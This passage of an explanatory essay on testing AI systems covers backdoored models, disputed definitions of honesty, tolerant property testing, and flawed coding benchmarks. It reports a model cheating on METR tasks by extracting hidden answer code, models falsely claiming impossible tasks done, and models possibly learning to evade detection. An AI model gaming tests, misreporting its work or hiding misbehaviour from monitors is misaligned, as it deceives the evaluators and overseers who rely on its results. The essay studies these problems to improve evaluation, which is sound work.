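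A common defence against maliciously altered inputs averages a model's answers over inputs close to the one it is given. This doesn't protect against a backdoor, because the attacker can corrupt the answers on all those nearby inputs without noticeably reducing the model's average accuracy. Self-correction avoids this problem by querying inputs from across the whole input region.

For yes-or-no inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues can build a complete replacement model if every form is equally likely and the correct rule is a combination of parities, each with a substantial weight. Juntas and shallow decision trees are rules of this kind. Since the suspect model is nearly correct, those parities also stand out in its answers, wherever the attacker has put the exception. The defender finds the parities by querying the suspect model, then estimates their weights from correctly labelled examples.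 Those weights don't depend on the suspect model, so the attacker has almost no influence over the replacement.

This works only if the suspect model is very accurate. If the correct decision depends on five answers, the smallest possible weight is 1/16, and the theorem requires the model to be wrong on at most about one form in 37,000. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the problem using the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector with 90% accuracy, which would be far too low.

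To replace a junta, the defender must reconstruct it, which is possible only by querying the suspect model or learning from scratch. For the weighted sum, the defender never learns the weights or whether the model contained an exception, and doesn't explain how the model works. The defender can therefore repair a model without understanding it, even if the exception is impossible to detect, but must understand something about the task the model performs.

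For many tasks, nobody has that knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers on different inputs are unrelated, repairing a suspect model takes about as many examples as training a new one. Their method also can't work for every distribution of inputs, because a learner that must handle any distribution gains little from choosing its queries. A bank could use self-correction on a model whose correct output is a fixed weighted sum of account balances, but it has no comparable rule for a chatbot that advises customers.

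## Properties that have no exact definition

A bank that wants to audit its advice chatbot could sample conversations and count those in which the chatbot gave dishonest advice. Somebody at the bank would have to decide whether the advice in each sampled conversation was honest.

Judging whether a bank's chatbot is honest is easy if it tells a customer that her account is free when it costs ten dollars a month. It is harder if she asks whether a savings account would suit her, and the chatbot lists the account's benefits without mentioning that another of the bank's accounts pays twice the interest. Every sentence is true, but some people would call the answer dishonest, while others would call it ordinary salesmanship. The same answer is also more misleading if the customer thinks she is talking to an independent adviser.

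Before testing for honesty, someone has to decide whether each such case counts as honest. There is also no agreed way to measure how far a system is from honesty. If every conversation counts equally, a chatbot that flatters one customer in 100 about her budgeting is as far from honest as one that hides a ruinous risk from one in 100. The bank could give serious lies more weight, but then it would have to decide how many false compliments are as bad as hiding one ruinous risk. "Harmless" raises the same problems. "Aligned" is harder still, because it usually describes a system's objectives, and nobody has defined which aligned system is nearest to a given one.

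### Three judges with the same rule book

Some developers write down how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in a long public document called the Model Spec. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three language models read it and judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied. The researchers had generated the requests to bring two values into conflict, so the responses were harder to judge than ordinary conversations.

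Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or unclear, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Pairs of these judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, which implies that all three agreed on only about 58%. Average pairwise agreement was 72%, compared with about 52% if the judges had flagged responses at random at the same average rate. That is 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, or a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42.

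Human judges might agree more or less often. But Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the document, not from oversights. In one case, a parent with religious objections asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false. Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The bank must likewise decide whether leaving something out makes a response about its savings accounts inaccurate.

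How an auditor combines judges' votes can matter more than the choice of judge. Zhang and colleagues looked at the requests on which five OpenAI models differed most. All five models failed on 9.7% of these requests when the judges decided by majority vote, and on 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough for a failure.

Some requests may have no acceptable response. Zhang and colleagues describe requests where helping could cause harm, which the document forbids, but refusing would break its instruction to assume that users have good intentions. If compliance means giving an acceptable response to every request, one such request means that no system can comply. The property is then an empty set, and a tester should accept no system until somebody decides which instruction takes priority.

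### Accepting systems that nearly comply

Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004) introduced the closest formal remedy, tolerant testing, in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*. A tolerant tester must accept every function within distance ε₁ of the property, not just those that have it exactly, and reject every function further away than ε₂.

A tolerant tester can allow for a small amount of disagreement about the definition. Suppose two readings of the bank's honesty rule give different verdicts on at most 3% of the chatbot's conversations. A chatbot that complies perfectly under one reading is then within 0.03 of complying under the other, so a tester with ε₁ = 0.03 must accept it under both. But if judges disagree on 42% of conversations, as they did on those difficult requests, ε₁ would have to be so large that the test would reject hardly anything.

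If a single conversation can reveal a violation, tolerance takes little extra work. An ordinary tester with ε = 0.1 can sample 29 conversations and reject the chatbot at the first violation. But 59% of the time, it will also reject a chatbot that breaks the rule in only 3% of conversations. A tolerant tester can instead sample 130 conversations and reject if at least eight contain a violation. The chances of wrongly rejecting a chatbot with a 3% violation rate and of wrongly accepting one with a 10% rate are then both below 5%.

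We can adapt the linearity test in the same way. We already know that a function at distance d from linear fails each check with probability at least d. Each check makes three queries, so the probability is also at most 3d. If the auditor makes 130 checks and rejects at eight failures, it will probably accept any function within 0.01 of linear and reject any that is at least 0.1 from linear.

According to *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (2021), Parnas and colleagues showed that any ordinary tester whose queries are uniformly random is slightly tolerant. If the tester makes q queries and the function differs from a compliant one on a share ε₁ of inputs, the chance that it queries any of those inputs is at most qε₁. This bound is useful only when ε₁ is well below 1/q. More tolerance usually requires an entirely new algorithm, and sometimes far more queries.

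### When tolerance multiplies the work

Blais and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose there are n possible forms, and the lender claims that its program approves at most a fifth of them. The distance weights each form by how often people submit it, which the auditor doesn't know.

Without tolerance, the auditor can pick forms at random from the full list and reject if the program approves noticeably more than a fifth of them. This works because an ε-far program approves at least (1 + ε)n/5 forms. The lender could repair such a program by keeping the n/5 approvals that come up most often in practice and reversing the rest. Because the program is ε-far, the reversed forms make up more than a share ε of applications. Each is no more common than any form the lender kept, so there are at least εn/5 of them. The auditor needs about 55/ε² queries to notice the excess over n/5, or 5,500 for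 ε = 0.1, no matter how many forms there are.

Now suppose the auditor must also accept programs that break the rule only on forms nobody submits, and consider a program that approves every form. If people submit only a fifth of the possible forms, the lender could reverse the decisions on all the others and no applicant would notice. The program is then at distance 0 from the property, so the auditor must accept it. If people submit every form equally often, the same program is at distance 0.8, and the auditor must reject it.

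The auditor can't separate these two cases by querying the program, because the program approves every form the auditor submits. The auditor has to collect real applications and estimate how many different forms are in circulation. Blais and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, any tolerant tester for this property needs on the order of n/log n queries. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 72,000 for a million possible forms and 48 million for a billion. This increase occurs even if the auditor is only required to accept programs at distance 0.

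Tolerance can also require many more queries when every form counts equally, unlike in the example, where the distribution is unknown. An ordinary tester can check in about k log k queries whether a program uses at most k answers. *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* (2023) shows that testers that choose all their queries in advance need a number of queries exponential in √k to accept programs within 0.1 of this property and reject those 0.2-far from it. *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* (Chen and Patel, 2023) proves that even testers that adapt their queries to earlier results need at least k raised to some power queries, and that this power grows as ε₁ and ε₂ get closer.

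The ordinary tester fails here because it counts how many groups of questions affect the decision. If a program follows five answers on 95% of forms and dozens of others on the rest, the tester will probably find too many groups and reject it. A tolerant tester would have to determine whether some five answers account for nearly all the decisions. *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties* (Fischer and Fortnow, 2006) constructs two properties for which a constant number of queries is enough for an ordinary tester but not for a tolerant one.

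All of these testers are given the set of acceptable functions. To find out whether a chatbot is within 3% of honest, the bank still needs to know which answers are honest. Tolerance therefore helps with systems that nearly fit a definition, but the auditor still needs the definition.

### One set of results, three scores

Even a measurement that looks exact can depend on a disputed definition. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

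The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Whether it "completed" such a task depends on how completion is defined, and METR calculated the result in three ways.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
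|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Someone who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because code that copies the expected answer is useless elsewhere. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so this method could underestimate its ability. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, which is partly why the second interval is so wide.

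METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It also notes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### Exact tests that reject correct work

METR had to decide how to count solutions that broke the rules. An exact test can also give the wrong result for solutions that followed them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and a program then runs tests the model hasn't seen. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

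OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests would run only if the solution contained a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

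The flawed problems in this sample make up at least 16% of the whole set, whereas Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the share at 5% to 10%. If nobody could solve that 16% fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. Some models also passed tests that should have been almost impossible, apparently because they had seen the problems or their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, along with the version of the software that had introduced it.

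OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, while others have tests that check so little that incomplete solutions pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, then at least a tenth of all the tasks are broken ones that the model passed. The reviewers also disagreed about what counts as broken. AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be.

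A solution can pass a sound test and still not be good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the software projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models, without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR corrected for inconsistency among them. They objected to some changes for their style and to others for breaking other code or not fixing the problem. METR notes that the models, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work.

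The correction was necessary because the maintainers' own standard isn't exact. METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of these.

### Research that is itself hard to judge

Programmers can at least run the code and see whether it works. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research often lacks such a check. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Most people can say whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define exactly what a bus looks like. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

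One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about alignment. Researchers can't safely release a powerful system to see whether it does serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and models with planted faults, and must judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. Combining the results is another such task. Ten papers might each give evidence that a system is safe, but if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they could all be wrong.

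In most fields, later work corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not be able to correct their mistakes in time, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They expect the problem to get worse if AI agents do the research. Developers train these agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. This argument is about future systems, and no experiment has measured how often such errors would pass review.

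### Testing something exact instead

Vague standards can still be useful. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care, and doctors decide whether a patient is fit for surgery, without a definition that settles every case in advance. Most cases are clear, and someone with the authority to decide can compare the others with earlier decisions.

The bank could similarly define an acceptable answer as one that at least two of three named judges would accept after reading the whole conversation and the bank's written policy. This property is exact if the judges give consistent verdicts. If they then accept the answers in all of 59 randomly chosen conversations, the bank can be 95% confident that the panel would reject fewer than 5% of the chatbot's answers. However, the test shows only what the panel would accept. If customers or a regulator don't accept the panel's reading of "honest",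 testing more conversations won't settle the dispute.

An auditor can also choose a narrower property that everyone would count as part of the vague one. For instance, it can give a model an impossible programming task and check whether the model claims to have completed it. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 did so in 29% of samples. The auditor doesn't need a complete definition of honesty to count that as a failure. But a model that never makes this false claim could still mislead a bank customer by leaving something out, just as forecasts that pass every consistency check can still be wrong.

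Passing a test establishes a vague property only if everything that passes has that property. OpenAI's audits found that coding tests often reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones. A formal proof can go wrong in a similar way if it proves a slightly different statement from the one its author intended.

An auditor can measure how good a substitute is by asking experts to judge a sample of the systems or answers that passed, as METR did with the maintainers. But the result may not hold for the next system, especially if its developer trained it to pass that test. If a model gives dishonest answers less often in tests, it may have become more honest or better at hiding its dishonesty.

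METR raises this problem in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's fairly open misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It says an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether they had, which a traditional evaluation before release doesn't provide.
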